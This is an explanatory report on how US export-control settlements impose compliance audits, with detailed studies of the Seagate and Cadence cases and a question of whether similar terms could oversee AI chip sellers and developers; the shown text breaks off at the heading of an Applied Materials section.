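# Export-control settlements that require audits, and whether they could bring oversight to AI companies

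## How US export-control cases end in audits

The United States restricts the export of many goods, software and designs that have both civilian and military uses. The main rules for these "dual-use" exports are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. When BIS accuses companies of breaking the rules, many settle. They usually pay a fine, and in some cases they also agree to export-compliance audits whose results go to the government.

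Some of the companies that have settled on these terms make hard drives, chip-design software or chip-making machines, and the same regulations cover the chips that run AI systems. Could similar settlements bring oversight to chip sellers, cloud providers and AI developers? Even if they could, it is unclear whether the auditors would learn anything about an AI system's safety, because an export audit checks what a company shipped, to whom, and under what licence.

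BIS also lets companies do some of these audits themselves. Its July 2025 *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* calls for two internal audits by Cadence, a Californian maker of chip-design software, though many people believe it required outside ones. Seagate, the hard-drive maker that settled in 2023, had to use an outside auditor for only one of its three audits.

### What the rules cover

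The EAR apply to "items", which BIS defines as commodities, software and technology. Technology includes information needed to develop, produce or use a product, so emailing a chip design abroad can be an export. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as one. The rules still apply after an item has left the United States, when someone re-exports it or transfers it to a new owner within the same foreign country.

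Most of this trade needs no licence. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each entry has a code. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Items covered by the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, and exporters can usually export them without a licence.

The Entity List imposes additional licence requirements on exports to particular recipients. BIS adds a foreign organisation when officials have reasonable cause to believe, on specific facts, that it is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee drawn from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, makes the decision. After BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology in February 2015, sellers needed a licence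 to send it any item subject to the EAR, including ordinary EAR99 software.

A listed organisation can get around a list of names by buying under an alias or through an affiliate. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule to extend the controls to affiliates of certain listed entities, then suspended it that November for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027.

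The Entity List on its own covers only items that are already subject to the EAR. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to some foreign-made goods because US technology or software played a part in making them. BIS (2023) explained the version that applies to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, when it announced the Seagate settlement. Since August 2020, sellers have needed a licence for goods made by an overseas plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself the direct product of specified US technology or software. The requirement applies when the seller knows that a listed Huawei company is a party to the deal, for example as buyer or end user. A hard drive built in Asia with no American parts can therefore need a US licence because of the machinery in the factory. John Sonderman, then the director of BIS's Office of Export Enforcement, advised companies selling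 to such customers to evaluate their entire manufacturing process.

### Civil and criminal liability

A company can break these rules without meaning to. BIS noted in a 2016 rule that it may impose administrative penalties even when a violation was not wilful, so it can bring civil cases in far more situations than prosecutors can bring criminal ones. A plain charge of unlicensed export requires only that the company exported something without the licence it needed.

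Some charges do depend on what the company knew, but the EAR define knowledge broadly. It includes both certainty about a fact and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids facts. Lawyers writing for NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, call such awareness an equal alternative to actual knowledge. In practice, a seller gains little by not asking who is behind a suspicious order.

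Criminal liability requires more, and only the Justice Department, not BIS, can pursue it. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) with Cadence lists the elements of the underlying offence: the defendant exported an item subject to the EAR, or caused or aided its export; the export needed a licence; the defendant failed to obtain one; and the defendant acted "knowingly and willfully". At trial, prosecutors would have had to prove each element beyond a reasonable doubt.

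BIS's penalty guidance describes wilfulness as deciding to act while knowing that the act would violate US law. This differs from knowledge of a high probability. A company might know exactly who its customer is without knowing that the sale needs a licence. BIS could fine that company, but prosecutors would struggle to convict it.

According to BIS's *Penalties*, the maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A criminal violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The civil dollar limit normally rises with inflation each year. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains that it did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented the publication of the price data needed for the adjustment.

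For large technology sales, only the "twice the value" limit matters much. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, still considers the current maximums too low, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. Bills before Congress could raise them, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies noted in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

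### From investigation to order

A case starts when the Office of Export Enforcement opens an investigation, often on its own initiative but sometimes because the company has reported itself, which BIS calls a voluntary self-disclosure. Many cases end during the investigation or soon after. BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* (2025) allows the office to close a matter with no action, or to send a warning letter if it suspects a violation but sees no need for a penalty.

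In a more serious case, the office prepares a proposed charging letter, which sets out the alleged violations and the facts behind them, and gives the company a chance to respond. The two sides then negotiate from this draft. If they agree on terms, they send a settlement agreement and a draft order to the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement. Under BIS's *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings*, the procedural part of the EAR, the order needs only the Assistant Secretary's approval to take effect, not a judge's. Neither side can appeal or reopen the case.

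If a company refuses to settle, BIS issues a formal charging letter. The company has 30 days to answer, and an administrative law judge hears the case if either side asks for a hearing. Except in cases about foreign boycotts, the judge only recommends a decision, which the Under Secretary who runs BIS can affirm, modify or set aside.

A company has little reason to take this route. BIS warns that the formal letter may list more violations than the draft did, and that settling will usually cost more once litigation has begun. Under this pressure to settle, a company may accept duties that go well beyond paying a fine, such as audits.

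If the evidence suggests a violation was wilful, BIS can refer it to the Justice Department, and the civil and criminal cases then run in parallel. The company signs a plea agreement with prosecutors and a settlement agreement with BIS. Each agency may give credit for money paid to the other, as both did with Cadence. BIS may also accept a lighter civil sanction if it thinks the criminal penalties will deter enough, so it cautions that a joint settlement is a poor guide to what it would demand in a purely civil case.

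### When BIS asks for an audit

The guidance sets out how BIS calculates the starting figure for a fine. For a single unlicensed shipment worth $10 million, the legal maximum is $20 million. If BIS does not consider the case egregious, the starting figure is up to $5 million if the company disclosed the violation itself and up to $10 million if it did not. In an egregious case, the starting figure is up to $10 million with disclosure and up to $20 million without it. Officials decide whether a case is egregious mainly on the basis of wilfulness or recklessness, awareness of the conduct, and harm to the aims of the controls.

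They then adjust the figure based on factors such as the quality of the company's compliance programme, its cooperation, and whether BIS would probably have granted a licence. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* notes that most settlements are below the maximum. Companies that disclose their own violations often avoid a fine altogether. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke lists Exyte, an engineering company that BIS fined $1.5 million in January 2026, among the few that had to pay despite disclosing.

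The guidance gives much less detail on audits. It allows the enforcement office, "in appropriate cases", to require staff training, other compliance measures, or "internal or independent audits by a qualified outside person". It contains no test for which cases are appropriate, or for choosing between the company's own staff and an outsider. The wording could mean that an outsider performs both kinds of audit, but the Cadence order, which mentions no outside auditor, shows that BIS does not apply it that way. Companies also can't safely predict the terms from earlier cases, because BIS states that they have no right to particular settlement terms, whatever it agreed with others.

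Less serious cases can also end in audits. When violations are not egregious and have caused no serious harm to national security, but deserve more than a warning, BIS may seek a settlement without a fine. The company instead accepts training and compliance requirements, and can lose its export privileges if it fails to meet them.

That threat is a denial order, which bars a company from taking any part in transactions subject to the EAR and bars other businesses from taking part in export transactions with it. This could be close to ruinous for a firm that depends on American chips or software. BIS can impose a temporary denial order without first hearing the company if it needs to prevent an imminent violation. The order lasts up to 180 days and can be renewed, for up to a year at a time if violations keep recurring. After certain criminal convictions, BIS can deny export privileges for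 up to ten years.

In settlements, BIS often imposes a denial order but suspends it on conditions. Seagate accepted an order suspended for five years. If a company breaks the conditions, for example by failing to deliver a required audit, BIS can ask the official who signed the order to lift the suspension, after giving the company notice. BIS may suspend part of a fine on similar terms, and under the guidance a company's limited ability to pay is one reason to do so. BIS can also enforce audits by making them a condition of the company's export licences, as it did with Cadence.

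### Who does the checking

After a case, the government follows up in four main ways, which the table lists from least to most intrusive. Individual orders vary, particularly in how an outside reviewer is chosen.

| Form | Who reviews | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The company | The company | The company | Prosecutors or BIS |
| Internal audit | The company's own staff, as a rule | The company | The company | BIS |
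| External audit | An unaffiliated consultant | Usually the company, within limits in the order | The company | BIS and the company |
| Monitor | An outsider who stays for a set period | A court or agency, or the company with its approval | The company | The court or agency, and usually the company |

A self-report is the company's own account of its compliance work, such as the reports Cadence must make to prosecutors during its probation. An internal audit is more demanding because the order sets the period, subject and deadline, and BIS can ask for the supporting records along with the findings. A company that deliberately hides a significant violation it finds risks a heavier penalty, and making a false statement to BIS is itself a violation. However, the auditors work for the company and decide how thoroughly to check.

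An external audit is done by a consultant outside the company's chain of command, though the company ordinarily hires the consultant. The consultant leaves when the audit is finished, while a monitor stays longer, often for years, and can see whether the company changes what it does. The company pays in all four arrangements, so payment is little help in judging a reviewer's independence. Who can appoint and dismiss the reviewer matters more, as does how much the reviewer is free to examine.

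Outsiders seldom learn what these reviews found. When a company settles before formal charges, the record BIS makes available consists of the proposed charging letter, the settlement agreement and the order. The audit reports go to the government afterward, sometimes more than a year later.

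## Seagate's 2023 settlement and its one outside audit

In April 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei without a licence. BIS called this the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history, "standalone" meaning that no other agency was part of the settlement. The order also required three audits of Seagate's export compliance, only one of them by an outsider. BIS's announcement left out that detail and mentioned only a "mandatory multi-year audit requirement".

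### The sales to Huawei

When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in August 2020, only three companies could make hard drives. Two of them soon said publicly that they had stopped selling to Huawei and would not resume without BIS's authorisation. Seagate, the third, kept selling to Huawei. At a conference that September, its chief financial officer said the company was still finishing its assessment but saw no particular restriction on keeping Huawei as a customer. Within days, Seagate was Huawei's only supplier of hard drives.

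The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters* lists 429 violations between August 17, 2020 and September 29, 2021, involving about 7.4 million drives worth about $1.1 billion. Seagate and Huawei grew closer over those months. In December 2020 they signed a three-year cooperation agreement that gave Seagate priority over Huawei's other suppliers, though no other company was still supplying Huawei with hard drives. In March 2021 Huawei committed to buying at least 5.2 million drives that year.

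Seagate also financed much of Huawei's buying by extending it credit. Between January and September 2021 it approved temporary credit lines totalling more than $1 billion, including one of $350 million within minutes. When it could not make enough drives for everyone, it cut an American customer's volume and moved the supply to China.

The law firm O'Melveny suggests in *Unparalleled $300 Million Civil Penalty for Export Control Violations* (2023) that the growth in sales helps explain the size of the fine. It also thinks Seagate should have taken its competitors' withdrawal as a warning. That seems right, because a company has good reason to check its reading of a new rule when the rule leads both of its rivals to give up a large customer.

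### The mistake about the rule

Seagate knew that Huawei was the buyer, so the case depended on whether a "major component" of the plants that made the drives was itself made with US technology. According to BIS, Seagate wrongly thought it had to evaluate only the last stage of manufacture rather than the whole process.

This mattered a lot because a hard drive goes through many steps before final assembly. Seagate used specialised machines to etch and coat the tiny parts that read and write data. It used a laser scanner from another supplier to check the disks for pits, bumps and stray particles. BIS determined that all these machines were direct products of controlled US technology.

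BIS treats such equipment as essential if it is involved in any stage of production, and the agency counted essential equipment as a "major component" of the plant. The laser scanner therefore met the test even though it only inspected the disks.

On January 27, 2021, the supplier of the etching and coating machines warned Seagate that the machines were made with controlled US technology. The supplier said that using them in any essential part of production, from engineering to quality assurance, would trigger the licence requirement for goods going to Huawei. Seagate continued shipping to Huawei for another eight months.

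Seagate gave its own account in its *Form 8-K* (2023), the notice that a listed company files with the US securities regulator after a major event. In the attached press release, chief executive Dave Mosley said the company had believed it was complying with all relevant export control laws when it made the sales. According to the release, Seagate settled partly because of the cost and risk of a long legal fight with the government and the size of the potential penalty.

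In the settlement, Seagate admitted the conduct and agreed not to dispute the allegations in public. Mosley's statement doesn't contradict that admission, because a civil violation does not have to be wilful. BIS described the problem as an incorrect interpretation. An honest mistake is plausible in September 2020, when the rule was less than a month old, but less so after the supplier's warning.

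### The fine and the suspended denial order

Seagate is paying the $300 million fine in 20 quarterly instalments of $15 million, from October 2023 to July 2028. If it misses one, the remaining balance may fall due at once. BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's net profit from the sales, but the legal maximum was twice the value of the transactions, or about $2.2 billion.

The harsher part of the settlement is a five-year denial of export privileges, which BIS suspended. BIS will waive it after five years if Seagate has made its payments and completed and submitted its audits on time. If Seagate misses a payment or audit deadline, BIS can activate the denial for a full five years and revoke Seagate's existing licences.

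If BIS activated the denial, other companies could not even repair or test the American machines already in Seagate's factories. Because Seagate depends on those machines, this threat probably gives BIS more leverage than the fine does.

However, only a problem with the payments or with completing and submitting the audits can trigger it. A bad audit result or a new export violation would not. If an auditor found that Seagate had made more illegal sales and Seagate submitted the report on time, Seagate would have met this part of the order. BIS could then bring a new case over those sales, because its promise to take no further action covers only the transactions in the 2023 charging letter.

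BIS also made compliance with the settlement a condition of any export licence that Seagate holds or seeks. This condition may matter near the end, because the five years run out in April 2028 with the last two instalments still unpaid. All three audits are due well before then.

### What the audit clause requires

BIS set the following schedule:

| Auditor | Period covered | Report due |
|---|---|---|
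| Outside consultant | 2021 to 2023, except the transactions already charged | May 1, 2024 |
| Seagate (internal audit) | 2024 and 2025 | May 1, 2026 |
| Seagate (internal audit) | 2026 | July 1, 2027 |

The law firm Thompson Hine describes the two later audits as "allowed to be internal". The order in fact requires it, stating that they "shall be" internal, but does not bar Seagate from hiring outside help for them.

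For the outside audit, Seagate had to hire "an unaffiliated third-party consultant with expertise in U.S. export control laws". BIS set no other requirements for independence or expertise, such as a minimum number of years of experience, a professional certificate, or a declaration of conflicts of interest. It also did not define "unaffiliated", so it is unclear whether a firm that had already advised Seagate on exports would qualify.

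Sources differ somewhat on whether BIS had a say in choosing the consultant. *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate for Export Control Violations* (2023), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the consultant as having sufficient expertise "as determined by BIS", but nothing in the order or the settlement agreement gives BIS that role. Under the agreement, no understanding or interpretation outside it can change its terms. Seagate told investors that it would choose the consultant.

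So BIS had no power to approve or reject the consultant in advance. It could presumably have objected afterward that the consultant lacked expertise or was not really unaffiliated, and that Seagate had therefore not completed the audit. But BIS would then have had to threaten a denial order over a finished report. A right to veto the consultant at the start would have been much easier to use.

The audits test only Seagate's compliance with the licence requirements in section 734.9 of the EAR, which contains the foreign direct product rules, although the order calls them audits of its "export controls compliance program". An auditor would mainly need to check whether Seagate had correctly identified which of its foreign-made products needed a licence, and for which customers. BIS also told Seagate to follow, in substance, the agency's sample audit module, a published template for such reviews,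 but did not explain how far the auditor should go into the parts that have little to do with section 734.9.

BIS left the charged transactions out of the audit. This made some sense, since BIS had already investigated them and Seagate had admitted to them. The consultant could instead look for illegal sales that BIS had missed and check whether Seagate had corrected its method. But this meant that nobody outside Seagate and the government had to explain how the company had misread the rule, or why it kept shipping after its supplier's warning.

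The schedule is also slow. After the outside report in May 2024, Seagate owed BIS no further audit until May 2026. If Seagate had made an illegal sale in January 2024, more than two years could have passed before an audit reported it to BIS, and Seagate's own staff would have done that audit.

Seagate must send the results of each audit, with any relevant supporting materials, to BIS's export enforcement office in San Jose. If an audit identifies actual or potential violations, Seagate must also promptly provide copies of the export control documents and supporting records. The word "potential" helps BIS because Seagate can't withhold the documents until its lawyers decide whether it broke a rule.

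Still, the report can reach BIS through Seagate. The consultant has no duty to report to BIS directly, and Seagate may read and comment on drafts. Seagate, which pays the consultant, has an obvious interest in a mild report, since anything new that an audit uncovers could lead to another case. The risk of a further penalty for misleading BIS discourages dishonesty, but a consultant can write a weak report without any false statement by checking only a small sample of sales.

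A chip seller or cloud provider that settled on the same terms would also choose its own auditor and have the same interest in a mild report.

### How the audits went

Very little is public. Neither BIS nor Seagate appears to have released the outside consultant's report, or even the consultant's name.

Seagate's filings to investors are the best place to look for the outside audit's results, but they are not very informative. Seagate's *Form 10-Q* (2026), which covers the quarter that ended on January 2, 2026, came well over a year after the audit was due. Its note on the settlement repeats that Seagate "has also agreed to complete three audits" but does not mention whether the consultant had finished, what the consultant found, or how BIS responded.

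The same filing is much clearer about the money. Seagate paid $30 million in the six months to January 2 and still owed $165 million, so it had paid $135 million in total, which matches the nine instalments due by the end of October 2025. (The order dates the tenth instalment January 1, 2026, but this looks like a slip for January 31, since the payments are meant to be three months apart.) Seagate's *Fiscal Q4 2026 Highlights*, which covers the fiscal year that ended in July 2026, still listed the company's ability to make these quarterly payments on time among its expectations.

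BIS also appears not to have activated the denial order. Seagate reported revenue of about $2.8 billion for the last quarter of 2025, and it could hardly have sold that much if other companies had been barred from supplying it. Most likely, Seagate delivered the outside report on time and BIS accepted it, though BIS may instead have overlooked a delay.

None of this shows whether the consultant found violations. BIS can close minor matters privately, so its silence is consistent with either a clean report or one that found several problems. There is no more public record of the first internal report, due in May 2026, than of the outside one. The last internal report is due in July 2027.

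The only other public consequence of the Huawei sales has been a pair of class actions, later combined, that investors brought in July 2023 against Seagate and two of its executives. The suits cover people who bought shares between September 14, 2020, the day of the finance chief's remarks about Huawei, and the announcement of the settlement with BIS. Seagate maintained that the claims had no merit, but in May 2025 the court allowed at least some of them to proceed.

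A year later Seagate agreed to pay $175 million to settle the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Seagate Reaches $175 Million Investor Settlement on Huawei Sales* (2026). The investors had alleged that Seagate hid from them that the sales broke the export ban. The agreement still needed court approval at the time of the report. A trial might have made more of Seagate's compliance records public, but the settlement makes that unlikely.

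## Cadence's 2025 plea and its two internal audits

Cadence's case was more serious than Seagate's. In July 2025 the company agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to violate export controls for supplying chip-design tools to a Chinese military university that used another name. It settled with BIS at the same time. Yet neither agreement requires an outside auditor. Cadence has to audit itself twice for BIS and report to prosecutors every year on its compliance.

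### Sales under another name

Cadence makes electronic design automation tools, the software and specialised hardware that engineers use to design chips and test the designs before manufacture. It sells to Chinese customers through a Shanghai subsidiary, Cadence China. One customer from 2002 was the "Central South CAD Center", or CSCC, an alias for the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). China's Central Military Commission supervises the university, which used American processors to build the TianHe supercomputers. US officials believe these machines support simulations of nuclear explosions.

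Cadence never got the licence it needed after the university joined the Entity List in February 2015, and BIS lists 56 exports to CSCC between September 2015 and September 2020, one of them only attempted:

| What Cadence supplied | Exports | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, sold | 10 | $21,961,775.28 |
| Software, sold | 17 | $2,625,845.00 |
| Chip-design technology | 7 | $10,790,751.00 |
| Hardware and related software, lent | 22 | $9,926,946.13 |
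| Total | 56 | $45,305,317.41 |

(The Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), a web page about the case, counts "at least 59" exports, but the plea agreement also gives 56.)

The items were not especially sensitive. BIS classed some as EAR99 and controlled the rest for anti-terrorism reasons. The exports were illegal because of the customer, and many employees at Cadence China knew its identity. According to the Department of Justice, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff on the day the university was listed that sales to it would now need licences. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Engineers installed Cadence hardware on the university's campus, which one technician described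 as "military based".

Staff outside China also had clues. Cadence's customer database listed CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist. The university has a building at 54 Deya Road. In April 2020 a credit manager reported finding "literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. Finance executives treated this as a question of whether CSCC would pay. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of goods to CSCC.

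Cadence had given its staff little reason to ask questions. It employed only one export control officer through 2019, and the account executive for CSCC earned almost half of their 2020 pay from commissions that may have come from sales to that one customer.

The sales ended because BIS tightened its rules on military customers, which led Cadence's compliance staff to review the company's Chinese accounts in mid-2020. They found no public record that CSCC existed, but in Cadence's own files they found contacts with university email addresses and signs that Cadence hardware was on the campus. Cadence dropped the customer in September 2020.

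This is some evidence in favour of internal audits, because the company's own staff found the proof in its records once they had a reason to look.

### The transfer to Phytium

But within weeks Cadence was arranging to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that supplied processors for the TianHe supercomputers and was not yet on the Entity List.

Cadence confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal entity, obtained verifiable addresses, and had Phytium sign a certificate promising that nobody connected with a listed organisation would use the products. But its employees already regarded CSCC and Phytium as "the same customer", as one put it. Cadence's annual inventory audit that winter required a separate letter for each account, as an employee explained, and Cadence sent both in one email to the same contact, whom prosecutors identify as a professor at the university.

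An auditor who checked only that the paperwork was complete might have found nothing wrong with either account. Cadence's lawyers were also concerned with the business side. A deputy general counsel handling the transfer asked colleagues whether trouble over CSCC's borrowed hardware "could affect revenue" on a new deal with Phytium.

Between November 2020 and February 2021, Cadence transferred software and chip-design technology to Phytium. BIS charged these transfers under General Prohibition Ten, which forbids a company from dealing in an item when it knows someone has already broken the regulations in connection with that item. BIS also charged Cadence with attempting to transfer the hardware. Cadence received a BIS subpoena in February 2021 and stopped dealing with Phytium on March 31, about a week before Phytium was added to the Entity List.

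### Downloads as exports

The last three of BIS's 61 charges have nothing to do with the university. When one of Cadence's customers joined the Entity List, the company had procedures for ending the relationship. But because of what BIS calls "system-level gaps", three of these former customers could still download Cadence's software:

| Former customer | Downloads after listing |
|---|---|
| Mikron, a Russian chipmaker | October 2016 to August 2018 |
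| Huawei | May 2019 to April 2021 |
| SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker | April 2021 to December 2021 |

The customers downloaded files themselves from Cadence's servers, and BIS treated those downloads as exports by Cadence that needed a licence. BIS does not allege that any Cadence employee approved the downloads.

BIS brought the charges even though most of the files were probably of little use to the customers. Cadence's software needs a licence key to run, and the company had withheld the keys for most of the downloads. That may have reduced the harm, but it did not prevent a violation, because BIS considers a file exported when the customer obtains it, whether or not the customer can run it.

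BIS also did not need to show that Cadence knew about the downloads. It charged the sales to CSCC under a provision that requires knowledge, or at least reason to know, but it charged the downloads under the general ban on prohibited conduct. So a company can commit this kind of violation by failing to close an account, and Cadence's failure recurred over five years with three well-known companies. The criminal case does not include any of the three.

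Fines for downloads alone could be small. BIS combined all of a customer's downloads into one charge and gave no dollar value for the downloads. If it had brought only these three charges, with no value to double, the flat limit per violation would have capped the total fine at about $1.1 million. BIS could presumably raise the limit by charging each download separately or by estimating what the software was worth.

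In the main scheme, too, university personnel downloaded software and design technology from Cadence's portals, some through accounts registered with Phytium email addresses. Sales staff also emailed licence keys to addresses at the university. An auditor could have learned a lot by comparing the portals' user accounts with the customer list. The same check would suit any company that distributes controlled files from its servers, including an AI developer if the rules cover its model files.

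### How the payments add up

The criminal fine is based on the gain from the offence, which the two sides agreed was $45,305,317.41, the full value of the exports. That figure includes the market value of hardware that Cadence only lent and of tools for which it never recorded revenue, so it is not the same as profit. The law allows a fine of up to twice the gain, or $90,610,634.82. Prosecutors took 20% off for Cadence's cooperation and compliance improvements, which left $72,488,507.86.

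Cadence also agreed to forfeit the $45.3 million itself as the proceeds of the crime. The rest of the sum comes from the settlement with BIS:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $72,488,507.86 |
| Forfeiture | $45,305,317.41 |
| Total criminal penalties | $117,793,825.27 |
| Plus payment to BIS | $47,656,000.00 |
| Less credit from prosecutors for part of the BIS payment | $24,832,507.86 |
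| Net total | $140,617,317.41 |

BIS's full fine was $95,312,000, twice the amount in the table. BIS suspended half of it until Cadence paid the criminal penalty, and agreed to count that half as paid afterward. Prosecutors set their own credit so that the criminal fine also came down to $47,656,000. Cadence therefore pays the same total in fines as it would have under BIS's order alone, split equally between the two agencies. The criminal case adds only the forfeiture and a $400 court fee.

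Relative to the legal limits, BIS was much harsher with Cadence than with Seagate. If each charge without a stated value counts at the flat limit, BIS could have fined Cadence at most about $100 million, and it imposed roughly 95% of that. Seagate's $300 million fine was about a seventh of its maximum.

### The two audits for BIS

BIS's order requires Cadence to complete two internal audits of its export controls compliance program. The first covers the 12 months from September 1, 2025, with a report due by March 1, 2027. The second covers the following 12 months, with a report due by March 1, 2028. Neither report was due as of December 2026.

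DLA Piper's *Cadence case signals DOJ and BIS priorities in export control compliance* (2025) describes the settlements as requiring "extensive remedial measures". That is fair, but the measures do not include a third-party audit. The order does not mention an outside consultant, and it does not require the auditors to have any particular qualifications or to be independent of the sales or legal teams.

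Cadence's audits are much broader than Seagate's, though, which test compliance with only one section of the regulations. Cadence's must cover every export, re-export and transfer that is subject to the EAR, as well as record-keeping and the parent company's oversight of Cadence China. They should therefore examine both weaknesses in the case, the failure to identify customers and the failure to cut off downloads. As with Seagate, BIS told Cadence to follow the agency's sample audit module but did not say how many transactions to check.

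The audits also start late. The last download that BIS charged was in December 2021 and the first audit period began in September 2025, so no audit under the order covers the more than three and a half years between. Unlike Seagate's outside consultant, who had to look back at recent sales, Cadence's auditors will examine only transactions made after the settlement, when everyone involved knew that BIS would read the results. BIS may have satisfied itself about the earlier years during its long investigation, but the order contains no such finding.

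Like Seagate, Cadence must send BIS its audit results and the documents behind any possible violation. The order adds that Cadence "may voluntarily disclose" violations that the audits uncover. This could greatly affect the quality of the audits, because BIS's guidance halves the starting figure for a fine when a company reports itself. A company that expects the discount has less to fear from a thorough audit, though it would still pay less if nobody found the violation.

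BIS has less leverage over Cadence than over Seagate because it did not impose a suspended denial order on Cadence. Under the settlement agreement, BIS may deny Cadence's export privileges for a year if the company fails to pay its fine in full and on time, but not if an audit is late. However, completing the audits on time is a condition of Cadence's export licences, so BIS could refuse or revoke those if the company misses a deadline.

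A missed audit could also let BIS reopen the original case. BIS promised not to bring further proceedings over the charged transactions on the condition that Cadence complies in full. The time limit for bringing them is paused until Cadence has submitted both audits and met its duties to prosecutors.

### Annual reports to prosecutors

The plea agreement sets up separate oversight by the Justice Department. Cadence agreed to three years of probation, during which it must commit no further crimes, maintain a compliance programme that meets the department's requirements, and report on it every year.

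Several of the requirements listed in an attachment to the plea would have helped in this case. Cadence must screen new customers, periodically review existing ones for export risk, and use technical controls to end access to sensitive technology. It must also give employees incentives to comply, which is sensible because the company paid large commissions on illegal sales. The executives in charge of the programme must have enough autonomy from management and the authority to report directly to the board.

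The programme must also include an "independent internal audit" of export procedures. The agreement does not define "independent", but the phrase probably refers to an audit by employees who do not report to the people whose work they check, rather than by an outside firm.

Cadence had to submit its first report within a year of signing, so by late July 2026 unless prosecutors allowed more time. The company uses this report to describe what it has fixed, propose further improvements and suggest what its later reviews should cover. It must then carry out at least two follow-up reviews, taking account of the prosecutors' comments on its earlier work. The first follow-up report is due within a year of the initial one, and the second at least 30 days before probation ends.

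This lets prosecutors object to a weak review plan before Cadence carries it out. BIS's order has no such step. Prosecutors can also ask for extra reports, and they may interview any officer, employee or agent of the company about anything in the reports that is not legally privileged. Interviews are valuable in this case because sales staff hid facts from the compliance team. In October 2019, for instance, a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly email and send a new version without its reference to the Chinese military.

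Cadence must promptly tell prosecutors about any evidence or allegation that it may have committed an export crime, rather than wait for its annual report. If BIS or another authority identifies a deficiency in its compliance programme, Cadence has 30 business days to tell prosecutors, provided the authority gives permission. The plea allows prosecutors to share what they receive with other parts of the government, so a company that reports to two agencies runs a risk if it gives them different accounts.

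At the end of probation, Cadence must provide two certificates signed by senior officers. One states that the company has disclosed everything the plea required, and the other that its compliance programme meets the requirements and is reasonably designed to prevent and detect violations. The agreement treats both as statements to the federal government, so an officer who knowingly signs a false one could face prosecution. But the compliance certificate is based on the officer's own "review and understanding", so an officer who was honestly unaware of a problem would not be lying.

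Prosecutors can request up to a year of extra probation if they decide that Cadence has knowingly violated the agreement or failed to meet all its obligations, and Cadence has agreed in advance to consent. They can also agree to end the oversight early if circumstances change enough to make the reports unnecessary. After a serious breach, they could prosecute Cadence again and use its own admissions as evidence.

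The public will probably see none of the reports. The agreement keeps them confidential unless both sides agree in writing to release one, prosecutors think their duties call for disclosure, or the law requires it. The stated reasons are that the reports are likely to contain business secrets, and that publication could discourage cooperation and hinder investigations. The concern about business secrets has some merit, because a company would write more guardedly if it expected competitors and shareholders to read its reports. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from judging whether self-reporting worked.

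### Why Cadence has no monitor

Prosecutors considered whether Cadence needed an independent monitor and concluded that one was "unnecessary". They gave three reasons in a short paragraph: the company's remedial work, the state of its compliance programme, and its agreement to report on itself. (The department's general policy on monitors comes up in connection with ZTE.)

From 2020, Cadence hired experienced compliance staff, formalised its training and improved its screening of customers and databases. It also dismissed two of the sales employees involved, one in 2021 and the other in 2024. The plea states that Cadence now has an effective compliance programme. Craig Missakian, the US Attorney for the Northern District of California, called the changes "a positive step" in the Department of Justice's announcement.

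Still, the agreement does not explain how prosecutors tested the new programme, and other parts of the agreement give reason for doubt. Cadence got no credit for disclosing the violations, because it had not reported them to prosecutors voluntarily and in time. It also lost some credit for cooperation because, prosecutors noted, it had failed to proactively obtain certain employee communications or to arrange interviews with certain employees in China.

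That second failure is directly relevant to the audits. Cadence China was at the centre of the scheme, yet the plea describes Cadence as handing over records it had collected outside China. Cadence's continuing duty to cooperate is also subject to local law, so Chinese restrictions could limit what prosecutors receive. An outside auditor or a monitor might face the same obstacle, but a monitor could tell the government directly which records it couldn't get, whereas Cadence's auditors report through Cadence.

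### Whether the court has approved the plea

The agreement still needed a federal judge's approval when the Justice Department announced the plea, Verdict reported. The two sides had asked the judge to accept the guilty plea and impose the agreed sentence on the same day. If the judge does not accept that sentence, either side can withdraw.

There appears to be no public announcement that this hearing has taken place. The department's web page on the case, last updated in September 2025, mentions only that Cadence agreed to plead guilty. Cadence's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its financial statements, confirms that the company paid the $140.6 million during fiscal 2025. The payment does not show that the hearing took place, because the plea agreement required Cadence to pay the criminal penalty within ten business days of signing, whether or not the judge had imposed a sentence.

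Probation starts on the day of sentencing, so until that date is known, nobody outside the case can tell when the last report and the officers' certificates are due. The two audits for BIS do not depend on the judge.

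## Applied Materials' 2026 settlement and the turn to internal audits

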